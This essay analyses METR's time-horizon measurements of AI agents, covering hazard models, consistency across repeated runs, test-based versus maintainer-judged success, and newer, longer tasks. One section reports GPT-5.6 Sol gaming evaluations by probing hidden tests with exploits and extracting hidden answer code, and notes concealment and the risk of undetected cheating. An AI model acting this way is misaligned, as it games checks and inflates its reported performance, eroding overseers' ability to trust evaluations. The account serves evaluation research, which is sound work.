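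According to Zhao, if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that is constant, falling or rising within each task. If the ratio is more than a quarter, only a rising hazard fits, given Zhao's assumptions about how tasks vary. For Opus 4.5, the ratio on METR's figures is 27/289, or 0.09, so the curve does not show which of the three applies.

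Zhao's fit of the same TH1.0 data, which uses a different procedure from METR's, put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at only 132 minutes. The fitted slope implies an 80% horizon of about 33 minutes, almost exactly a quarter of that. On TH1.1 the same procedure gives 294 and about 52 minutes. The 50% horizon and the size of the gap change a lot between these fits, but we can't tell from any of them whether the hazard within a task rises, falls or stays constant. We can't tell from a Weibull shape below 1 either. From Hamilton's estimate of 0.6, we can conclude only that the hazard within a task could not be falling faster than a shape of 0.6 implies.

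### What repeated runs add

Zhao also used METR's repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance that two separate runs both survive an hour equals the chance that one run survives two hours. This is true for any hazard, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. In the example above, both runs succeed on 59% of one-hour tasks, and single runs succeed on 59% of two-hour tasks.

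One can therefore plot the chance that a single run succeeds and the chance that two runs both succeed against human time, and measure the horizontal distance between the two curves. With a constant hazard, the distance is exactly one doubling of human time. It is less than one doubling if the hazard rises within a task, because one two-hour run is then riskier than two one-hour runs, and more than one doubling if the hazard falls.

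Zhao found no model whose whole 95% interval lay above one doubling, so the data contain no good evidence of a falling hazard. The whole interval lay below one for each of the five strongest models in TH1.0, which suggests a rising hazard. Opus 4.5's distance was 0.43, with an interval from 0.16 to 0.79. Zhao based these estimates on pairs of runs that METR had started at different times, to guard against runs that failed together because of a shared technical fault.

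This result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that runs of the same task are otherwise independent and that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. If either assumption is false, the distance can be wrong. The results also depend on how METR got its human times. In TH1.1, nine of the ten strongest models had intervals wholly below one, but none did when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed completing.

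Even if the numbers are right, they may not describe what happens as an agent works. Zhao has to assume that a four-hour task behaves like the first four hours of a longer one, which nobody can check because METR's data never contain the same task at two lengths. Without that assumption, the result means only that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time humans need. This could be because errors compound or because long tasks require harder ideas.

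The evidence on hazards is therefore weaker than either side suggests. Hamilton's falling hazard could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, and Zhao's rising hazard depends on untested assumptions and a choice of data. I think the best supported of these findings is Zhao's negative point that time-horizon curves can't show that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task.

### Some tasks always succeed and others always fail

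According to METR, a 50% success rate on tasks of a certain length falls somewhere between having a 50% chance on every task and always solving the same half of them. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance on every task, six runs would all have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

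Across METR's data, an agent's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that this would happen about 60% of the time if the runs were independent and the agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans. That baseline is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent.

Tasks that take humans the same time differ so much in difficulty for an agent that the 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks the agent can do, and only partly how consistently it does them. This fits a result Zhao cites from Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's 2026 preprint on METR's data. Requiring four successes out of four shortened the average 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.3, compared with the factor of four expected under a constant hazard.

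Nguyen and Fithian also found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, a range that includes Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If an agent does about equally well on 5-minute and 25-minute tasks, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon by many minutes. Their statistical models predicted held-out results better than a logistic curve with a shared slope, but most of the improvement came from older AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest AI models the curves nearly coincided, so the flat range probably explains little of the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons.

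Agents look less consistent in other tests. AI as Normal Technology's *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* reports an experiment in which agents attempted general-assistant and simulated customer service tasks five times each, with the instructions reworded each time. The researchers also tested how agents coped when tools failed. They found that accuracy had improved substantially over 18 months but reliability only modestly, and that agents often failed to repeat a success. METR's tasks have fixed instructions and a stable environment, which probably makes results more consistent across runs than they would be in ordinary work.

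The same project's findings, published by Princeton, also show that agents had become better at matching their average confidence to their average success, but no better at telling which tasks they would solve. This matters for sustained agency because an agent that knew which tasks it reliably fails could ask for help or choose another route early.

### Moss and the 80% horizon

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss (2026) fitted a model in which each task has its own difficulty as well as a human completion time, and distinguished two meanings of an 80% horizon. The typical horizon is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has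 an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length, which is what someone assigning work would want to know.

Suppose an agent attempts equal numbers of easy, average and hard tasks of the same length, and succeeds on 80% of those of average difficulty. If the easy tasks are 3 logits easier and the hard ones 3 logits harder, it succeeds on 99% of the easy tasks and 17% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is about 65%, because the rate can rise by at most 20 points on the easy tasks but can fall much further on the hard ones. If it instead succeeds on 50% of the average tasks, the same spread gives 95% and 5%, and the overall rate stays at 50%, so the two definitions agree for the 50% horizon.

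Moss found that the typical and marginal 80% horizons differ by roughly a factor of ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical horizon was about 21 minutes, and its marginal horizon was 0.8 minutes. If horizons keep growing exponentially, the typical 80% horizon will reach one month in about February 2029 and the marginal one in about October 2030.

Moss at first claimed that METR reports the typical horizon and so overstates what agents can reliably do. People who work with METR disagreed in the comments. METR's curve includes every task at each length, hard and easy, so it is closer to the marginal horizon. Moss conceded that the claim about METR's method was wrong but wasn't convinced that METR's figure was marginal either.

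The size of the gap is also disputed. For what was probably Opus 4.5, Moss's typical horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one about 5, while METR's figure on TH1.1 was 42. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model and got 80% horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in METR's estimates of human time as real differences in difficulty. A wrong estimate makes a task look unusually easy or hard. Barry found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so these errors could be large.

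I would therefore treat any single 80% horizon as accurate to within a factor of several at best. I am more confident that if tasks of the same length vary widely, the average task is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail a random one.

### Work made of many dependent steps

These findings matter most for long projects, where one failed step can spoil everything after it. Suppose a project has ten different steps that must all succeed, and an agent succeeds on 80% of steps of that kind. If the outcomes of the steps are independent, the agent finishes the project about 11% of the time. This holds whether the agent has an 80% chance on each step or always succeeds on 80% of such steps and always fails on the rest.

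The two cases differ when the agent can try again. If each step has an 80% chance of success and the agent can tell when it has failed, three attempts per step raise the chance of success to 99.2% for each step and 92% for the whole project. If one step in five is of a kind the agent never solves, further attempts don't help, and the project's chance of success stays at 11%.

METR's repeated runs suggest that real tasks lie between these extremes. GPT-5 had mixed results on a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon. If it succeeds half the time on those, three attempts would raise its success rate near that horizon from 50% to about 63%, compared with 88% if it had a 50% chance on every task. Both figures assume that the agent finds out when an attempt has failed, which it would have to judge for itself if the goal were loosely stated.

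Reliability also affects which instrumental steps are worthwhile, such as spending three days on a tool that makes later work 1.2 times faster. That tool is worth getting only if the chance of failure is below about 6% per eight-hour day of human work. On Ord's constant-hazard reading, Opus 4.5 has a 68% chance of failing in each such day, and it would need a 50% horizon of about 90 hours, or 11 working days, to reach the 6% limit. But if its failures are concentrated in particular kinds of task, its failure rate could be much lower on a project made up of tasks it reliably solves, and the tool might already be worth getting there. An average over mixed tasks can't show which projects justify a long-term investment.

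Opus 4.5's two horizons don't show how well it recovers from errors. Its 50% horizon is 10.7 times as long as its 80% horizon. If a task at the 50% horizon were a chain of independent tasks at the 80% horizon, Opus 4.5 would complete it only about 9% of the time, but METR's fitted curve gives 50%. One possible reason is that Opus 4.5 notices and fixes mistakes during long tasks. Another is that the short tasks it fails include steps requiring an unusual skill it lacks, and such steps are rarer in METR's long tasks. The fitted curve would be the same in both cases.

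Distinguishing them requires a different experiment. Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, with each shorter version being the start of the longer one, and running every version repeatedly. Researchers could also plant errors at known points and see how often an agent repairs them. The results would show directly whether an agent becomes more or less likely to fail as it works, and how much of its success on long tasks comes from recovering from errors.

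## What counts as success: automatic checks, usable work and cheating

METR, Ord and Hamilton all fitted their curves to a list of successes and failures compiled by a program. At about eight runs per task, the original suite required well over a thousand runs for each model, and anyone grading by hand would have to repeat that work for every new model. A program grades the runs quickly and applies the same standard to models from 2019 and 2025.

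Automatic scoring requires every task to end in something a program can judge. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the preprint of METR's study, say this restricts the form of solutions and tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on sensible value judgments. They list it as one of five ways their tasks differ from real work. The other four are the absence of other agents, loose limits on resources, few tasks that punish a single mistake, and an environment that mostly stays the same until the agent acts. METR avoided tasks where one mistake can be fatal, as in chess, partly because timing people on them would have been more expensive.

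A six-week effort to get small shops to use payment software differs from METR's tasks in all five ways. Rival firms respond, the budget runs out, one rude email can lose a customer for good, the market changes while the agent waits, and no program can check whether the shops are satisfied.

### Success on messier tasks

To find out how much these differences matter, Kwa and colleagues had two contractors and one METR researcher label the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. A task's messiness score is the number of factors that apply. Some factors restate the five differences and others are more specific. One applies if a weak but qualified person would have a better than 20% chance of making a mistake in the first half of the task that permanently lowers the score they can get. Another applies if the agent can't easily tell whether it caused an effect, for example when it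 is tuning a distributed computing system that sometimes slows down for unrelated reasons. A third applies if a solution could meet every written condition and still be useless, and the scoring catches this. An example is a small language model with a good score that needs a minute to produce each token.

Among tasks that take people equally long, models did worse on the messier ones. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that no model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half. That figure is low partly because messier tasks also tend to take people longer. Raters judged messiness using a list of factors that METR expected to trouble current models, and Kwa and colleagues admit that this may make the effect of messiness look stronger than it is.

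Even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

A small METR experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. In the original task, the agent searches a set of folders for a fact in "the AR report". METR also made a messier version with meaningless file names, random numbers for folder names, and a prompt that no longer named the report. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the real title was "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly and found the answer more often.

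The preprint's notes on individual runs are more informative about judging progress. In one task, the instructions mentioned a local file that documented an interface, but agents typically guessed how the interface worked and opened the file only after an error. In another, agents had to read a file with an unknown text encoding. They tried one encoding after another, and METR never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified it. These agents, from 2024 and early 2025, found out they were wrong when the computer rejected something, a signal they would not get from a shopkeeper who ignored a bad sales pitch.

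### A reviewer reads work that passed the tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compares automatic and human judgments of the same work. METR took 18 issues (requests for fixes or new features) from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, 1.3 hours on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues without seeing the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

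The agent passed all of those tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's reviewers then read 15 of its patches (proposed code changes) and judged whether a maintainer could merge them into the project without substantial extra work. None met that standard, including the four that had passed every test.

One of those four had got the core of the task wrong in a way the tests did not detect. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and two had other problems such as verbose or brittle code. The patches that failed the tests had most of these secondary faults at similar rates. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that passing the tests was good evidence that the code worked and weak evidence that it was usable.

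The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job had taken the maintainers. These are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code. If they are roughly right, the agent had done about two thirds of the work, and the rest was meeting requirements that no test enforced.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 38% of issues averaging 1.3 hours, close to its rate of roughly 50% on METR's usual tasks of about an hour. METR takes this as evidence that its usual tasks are about as hard as the core logic of real ones. The agent fell short on the standards around that logic, which it had to keep in mind while solving the main problem. An agent pursuing a loosely stated goal has to do the same for much longer, because the instructions leave out most of what the goal implies.

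The study probably overstates the problem for much ordinary software. Both projects are large and mature, with hundreds of contributors and strict standards. METR used a simple harness and spent only a few hours on the prompt. It chose issues for which a maintainer had written good tests, so the issues may be unusually well defined. In several runs the agent found the maintainer's own solution on GitHub, and METR left those runs out.

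### What maintainers would accept

In March, METR (2026) ran a larger study than the August comparison, whose reviewers did not maintain the projects. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues in which an agent's patch succeeds if it passes the project's tests. The three projects account for 95 of those issues.

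The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would in ordinary work, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier and approved only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score, so if the maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 50%.

After this adjustment, test scores were still about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores, compared with 35 points without it. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Even when METR counted as successful every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, scores were still about half of the test scores.

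METR then fitted time horizons to both sets of verdicts:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

METR estimates that the overstatement is roughly sevenfold for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The horizons behind this estimate are not comparable with METR's usual ones, which are above two hours for GPT-5. They are based on estimates of how long an engineer who already knows the code would need, and few SWE-bench issues take long enough to show precisely where a model's success rate falls to 50%. If METR fitted the maintainers' raw decisions, as its description suggests, some of the gap also comes from the reviewers'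 strictness, since they rejected nearly a third of the human patches too.

The models came out between mid-2024 and September 2025, so the newest is more than a year old and predates Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The reasons for rejection changed over that period. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 produced fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only fault was poor code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

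METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer feedback, while human contributors usually revise their patches after comments. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. These caveats matter less for sustained agency than for office software work, because an agent pursuing a loosely stated goal often has no reviewer and has to apply a reviewer's standards itself.

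OpenAI notes that tests taken from open-source projects can also be too strict, because their writers wanted to validate one particular change and not every acceptable solution. METR looked for this error in a sample of 27 issues and found it in one. In these three projects, at least, the tests were mostly too lenient.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

An agent can also pass a check without attempting the work. In June, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the TH1.1 tasks and detected more cheating than it had in any other public model in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when an agent raises its score by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

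METR usually counts a cheating run as a failure, which gives Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five working years. Counting the cheating runs as successes gives more than 270 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates this to nearly seven full-time weeks, and notes that the 11.3-hour figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's.

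Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It solves the task honestly twice, fails twice and cheats six times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the cheating runs are discarded, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Each rule makes a different assumption about how those six runs would have gone without cheating. Counting them as failures assumes the agent would never have solved the task, which is probably too harsh. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in the other four runs, which is too generous if agents cheat mainly when they are stuck. If the agent cheats in all ten runs, discarding them leaves no data on the task, as happened with several of METR's most informative long tasks.

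The 270-hour figure is about 24 times the 11.3-hour figure, or 4.6 doublings. That is 13 months of progress at METR's fastest estimate of the trend, one doubling every 89 days, and about two years and seven months at one doubling every 207 days. The decision about how to label some runs therefore changes the measured horizon as much as several generations of models do. The suite was already sensitive near its upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved Opus 4.6's horizon from about 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

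METR concluded that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, that Sol could not fully automate AI research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR based the comparison with other models on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is reasonable, but Sol can't serve as a new data point for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret Sol. OpenAI also had to approve the text before publication, although METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

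Sol's cheating is mixed evidence on sustained agency. The model came up with the subgoal of looking for the hidden tests on its own and carried it out. Getting information first to score better later is also a simple case of instrumental reasoning, though well within a single task. But the same behaviour is a failure to keep to the goal, because Sol pursued the score instead of the working solution it was told to produce. An agent told to win over small shops might similarly report sign-ups from shops that never open the software, if its employer counts sign-ups.

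METR thinks the harness prompts and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how much a model cheats. Some of the 24-fold gap may therefore come from how METR set up the test, and a developer who wrote clearer rules might see a smaller gap.

METR found some reassurance in how openly the model misbehaved. OpenAI had monitored internal use of the model, found cases of cheating and concealment, and shared them, so METR expects that worse behavior would also be noticed. METR adds that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Undetected cheating also affects time horizons. The 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, because a run in which a model cheats unnoticed counts as a success. A model that cheated more discreetly would therefore get a longer horizon, and the published figure would not show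 why.

### Witkin's critique and the growth rate

METR acknowledges that the messiness factors capture some of what separates its tasks from hard real-world ones. Witkin argues that, if so, the headline result should be the chart on which no model reaches 30%, and that METR's famous chart owes its influence to the less realistic half of the data.

Witkin adds that models may have seen some of the answers. About 34% of the full HCAST collection has public solutions. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used, and found public solutions for 11 of them and public task descriptions for another 10. A model that remembers a solution passes the check without doing the work, much as Sol did, but nobody would call it cheating or notice it in the record. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, self-selected group of professionals, which affects the human times and not the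 scoring.

The critique is strongest when it applies to the trend in agents' abilities as well as their current level. AI companies train agents with rewards that a program can compute, so agents should improve fastest on work that a program can check. METR itself raised this possibility in August 2025. If this has happened, the rising line on METR's chart shows agents getting better at the kind of task they are trained on, and progress on messy work could be much slower.

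METR's results are some evidence about AI, although Witkin said in the comments on his Transformer essay that readers should not change their beliefs at all because of them. Of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the hidden tests, three out of four had the core logic right, and the estimated work left over was about a third of the job. Witkin's preferred figure also has problems, since it mixes the effects of messiness and length and covers no models newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

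METR's defenders can accept most of the critique and answer that stricter scoring lowers every model's horizon by a similar factor without changing the growth rate. This would be a strong reply where forecasts are concerned. Kwa and colleagues calculate that halving every horizon would delay the arrival of a one-month horizon by only 0.6 years, while making the doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. By the same arithmetic, a sevenfold cut like Claude Sonnet 4.5's would delay it by about 1.7 years.

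Their messiness analysis supports the reply. Success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of levelling off on the messier half. But even the messier tasks were only slightly untidy, and a program scored nearly everything in both halves, so the analysis can't detect a slowdown that appears only when no test exists.

The maintainers' verdicts are more direct evidence on this, and they lean the other way. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The fitted horizons of the first and last models differ by a factor of 12.5 under the tests but only four under the maintainers' verdicts. METR's central estimate is that the doubling time is almost 10 months longer under the maintainers' verdicts. The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* disputes that the merge rates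 are rising at all.

This evidence is weak. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from 158 months longer to 2 months shorter, and METR says it is hard to take an interval that wide seriously. The 9.6-point difference shrinks to 4.1, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that were the best available at release are included. For scikit-learn alone, the sign reverses. Five models are too few to establish a trend, and the data are compatible both with a constant factor and with much slower progress on work that people would accept.

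GPT-5.6 Sol is clearer evidence against a constant factor. Its horizon varies 24-fold depending on how METR treats cheating, whereas a model that never cheated would get the same horizon under all three rules. The correction for strict scoring therefore differs between models, and it was largest for one of the newest. If later models cheat more often or hide it better, a chart that counts even some of the cheating as success will rise faster than the underlying ability.

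The maintainers' study also covers a narrow kind of work. The human solutions in it changed about 17 lines of code on average, and somebody had already written down what was wrong. Lee argues that the complications of ordinary workplaces will matter more as tasks lengthen to weeks or months. If he is right, the overstatement, which was sevenfold on tasks of under an hour, is likely to be larger on month-long tasks, and dividing METR's horizons by a fixed number would not correct for it.

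## METR's November 2026 tests with longer and judgment-heavy tasks

By the spring of 2026, TH1.1 had few tasks left that the best agents failed, and it needed such tasks to rank them. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and none took longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had been released two months earlier. Lee notes that nobody could say whether progress had sped up or the jump was a statistical artefact. On Twitter, David Rein of METR urged readers to take literally the group's warnings that the measurement was "extremely noisy".

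On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on a longer collection, TH2, and on tasks that call for judgment.

### Why the top of TH1.1 was so noisy

Researchers learn little about an agent's horizon from tasks it nearly always solves. With METR's curve, the information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of success. METR therefore learns as much from one attempt at a task the agent solves 50% of the time as from about 13 attempts at a task it solves 98% of the time. As a result, Opus 4.6's horizon estimate depended mainly on the longest few dozen tasks.

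METR calculates its confidence intervals by redrawing the data many times and refitting the curve each time. Each redraw picks from the suite's 80 or so task families at random, with repeats, then picks tasks within them and attempts on those tasks. If all of an agent's failures on long tasks come from three families, about 5% of the redraws will include none of the three, and the curves fitted to those redraws will hardly fall at all. A 95% interval cuts off only the highest 2.5% of redraws, so its upper end will be very far out. This probably explains much of the lopsidedness of Opus 4.6's interval, which runs from about 5 hours, less than half the central estimate, to 66 hours, 5.5 times the central estimate.

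Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR shows that a few tasks can have a large effect on a model's estimated time horizon. The instructions and solutions for about 15% of TH1.1's tasks are public, including all five of its RE-Bench tasks. When Barry refitted the curves with only the private tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

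Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 success rate | Opus 4.6 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Train a small chat model by reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Get a language model to solve contest problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best settings for a large training run | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a model's scrambled word table | 50% | 100% |

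One possible explanation is memorized solutions, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Barry also notes that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general, and these tasks are optimization problems. He suspects that the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can move a horizon. The third task in the table comes closest to requiring an agent to plan ahead, so the rise from 25% to 86% is relevant to sustained agency, although the improvement may simply come from Opus 4.6's greater knowledge of training.

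Barry concluded that the choice of tasks is the main source of uncertainty in METR's results, often a factor of two in both directions. The confidence intervals already include how much the horizon would change if METR drew new tasks of the same kinds, but not how it would change on kinds of task that METR never collected.

### How a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the horizon

The fitting mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 shows the same weakness. METR's software was supposed to choose, for each model, the horizon and slope that made the observed successes and failures most likely, but it also subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of the slope. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a fit from following random noise. Here there was no good reason to pull the slope towards zero, and the penalty made every curve slightly too flat.

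For a strong model, a flatter curve means a longer horizon. For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks has a logit of 2.2 at that length. If its logit falls by 0.6 with each doubling of human time, it reaches zero after 3.7 doublings, and the 50% horizon is 12.6 hours. If the drop is 0.55 per doubling, the horizon is 16 hours. An 8% error in the slope becomes a 26% error in the horizon because the curve is extrapolated far beyond the tasks that determine its height. For weak models, the flatter curve shortened the horizon, because most of METR's tasks are longer than those models' horizons.

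The correction lowered recent models' horizons more than those of earlier models, so the mistake had also made recent progress look a little faster than it was. But the largest cut, 20%, is small compared with an interval whose upper end is twelve times its lower end.

### Errors in the human times

Barry was least sure about the effect of errors in the human times. Using tasks that several people had completed, he estimated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. For times that a researcher only estimated, the factor is four. The geometric mean of several attempts is more accurate than a single attempt.

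Errors of this size tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are. If a suite had 40 tasks that really take four hours and ten that take 16, and a tenth of the time estimates were at least four times too high, METR would list four of the four-hour tasks at 16 hours or more. It would also list about half of the 16-hour tasks, or five, at that length. Four of these nine tasks would really take four hours, and an agent that solved them would get credit for 16-hour work.

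Barry tried two corrections. The cruder one treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. Some horizons were still above eight hours, which he took as a sign that the long horizons were not caused by a few tasks whose lengths had been wildly overestimated. However, a horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation when no task in the data is longer than that, so the result is reassuring about the estimates but doesn't address the lack of long tasks.

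For the other correction, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), Barry added more random error to the human times, refitted the curves, and measured how much the horizons grew. He then extrapolated backwards to estimate the horizons without any error. For example, if doubling the noise multiplies a horizon by 1.43, removing the noise should divide it by 1.43, so a 12-hour horizon would become 8.4 hours. Barry's central estimate was a cut of about 30% for the leading models, but he could not rule out anything from no cut to a 60% cut.

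*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, included the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. This makes hard tasks count as longer, and it raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Combined with Barry's 30% cut, this gives between 90% and 103% of the published figure, so the two corrections roughly cancel, though they would do so only by luck. With Barry's full range, the combined correction could be anything from halving a horizon to raising it by half.

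ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous blogger who had AI write nearly all of the analysis code, also asked what would happen if the people METR timed were systematically slow or fast. An error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which agrees with METR's own 2025 check.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias, that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, because METR has not released the necessary data. If the people timed on eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those timed on one-hour tasks, a model whose measured horizon rose from one hour to eight would have gone from one hour to 16 by the standard of the one-hour group. That is four doublings instead of three, so the true doubling time would be a quarter shorter than the measured one.

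### Timing work that takes weeks

TH2 contains longer tasks, and paying people to do them is expensive. In the original study, nearly half of the human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed. At that rate, METR would need about six attempts, or up to 240 hours of paid work, to get three successful completion times for a task that takes one working week. Ten such tasks would take about as much human time as the original study.

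METR relies on estimates instead, at least for part of the new collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the update uses estimated human times for its long tasks, which go well beyond the original suite, and that METR also added some more open-ended work. If these estimates are as accurate as the ones Barry checked, a task estimated at 100 hours has an 80% chance of taking between 25 and 400 hours. That range spans four doublings, or about a year of progress at METR's fastest estimate of the trend.

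Random errors in the time estimates partly average out over many tasks, so the horizon of a model tested on all of them should be more precise than the individual estimates. An error shared by all the long estimates would not average out. Barry could measure the accuracy of estimates only on tasks short enough for someone to have finished them under timed conditions, and nobody knows whether people judge a month of work as accurately as a day.

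According to Newsroom America, the study found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The outlet gives the pace on the original plot as one doubling every four months, which is closer to METR's later estimates for recent models than to the seven months in the 2025 paper. Continued exponential growth on longer tasks is evidence against the simple sceptical view that agents would stall as soon as tasks took longer than a working day. If agents never repaired their errors, they should very rarely succeed at tasks lasting weeks.

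The longer tasks also leave more room for instrumental reasoning. A tool that makes later work 1.2 times faster is worth getting if it takes less than a sixth of the time the remaining work would otherwise need. In a 30-hour task, the longest in TH1.1, an agent should spend at most five hours on such a tool. In a task of three working weeks it could spend up to 20 hours, which might be enough to write a proper testing system or run preliminary experiments. An agent with a short planning horizon is therefore at a greater disadvantage in TH2 than in TH1.1.

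### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The judgment tasks test whether an agent can tell good work from bad when no program can. TH1.1 barely tested this. METR chose tasks that matter for automating AI research. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers rate the design. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is a loosely stated goal. The designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring, find tasks that require it, and foresee how an agent could score well without having it. A design can look complete and still be worthless, as METR has found with, for example, tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that few runs were honest.

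Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile if the bar is usefulness, but they are consistent if the bar is lower, so that a design can be a respectable attempt without being one a METR researcher would want to run. Either way, the models have improved, and the best are around the point where experts start to take a design seriously.

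These verdicts don't show the rate of progress because they aren't on a numerical scale. Going from clearly below a bar to slightly above it could be a small step or a large one. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the study, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. Knowing how often the same raters reject designs by people would also make the rejections easier to interpret. The maintainers who reviewed AI and human patches for METR in March rejected nearly a third of the human ones, and reviewers have much more to disagree about in an evaluation design than in a bug fix.

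Models fell short of human performance at judging the philosophical arguments. This takes a narrower skill than designing an evaluation does, because the model only has to assess an argument it is given. An agent working for weeks on an open question needs this skill constantly. If it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, it can't tell whether its latest draft is better than the previous one, and more working time will not help it much.

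No program can establish how good a philosophical argument is, so a test like this has to score models on their agreement with some group of people. A model that judged arguments better than those people would lose marks wherever it was right and they were wrong. That is unlikely to explain the present results, but it means this kind of task can show a model's progress only up to the level of the people it is compared with.

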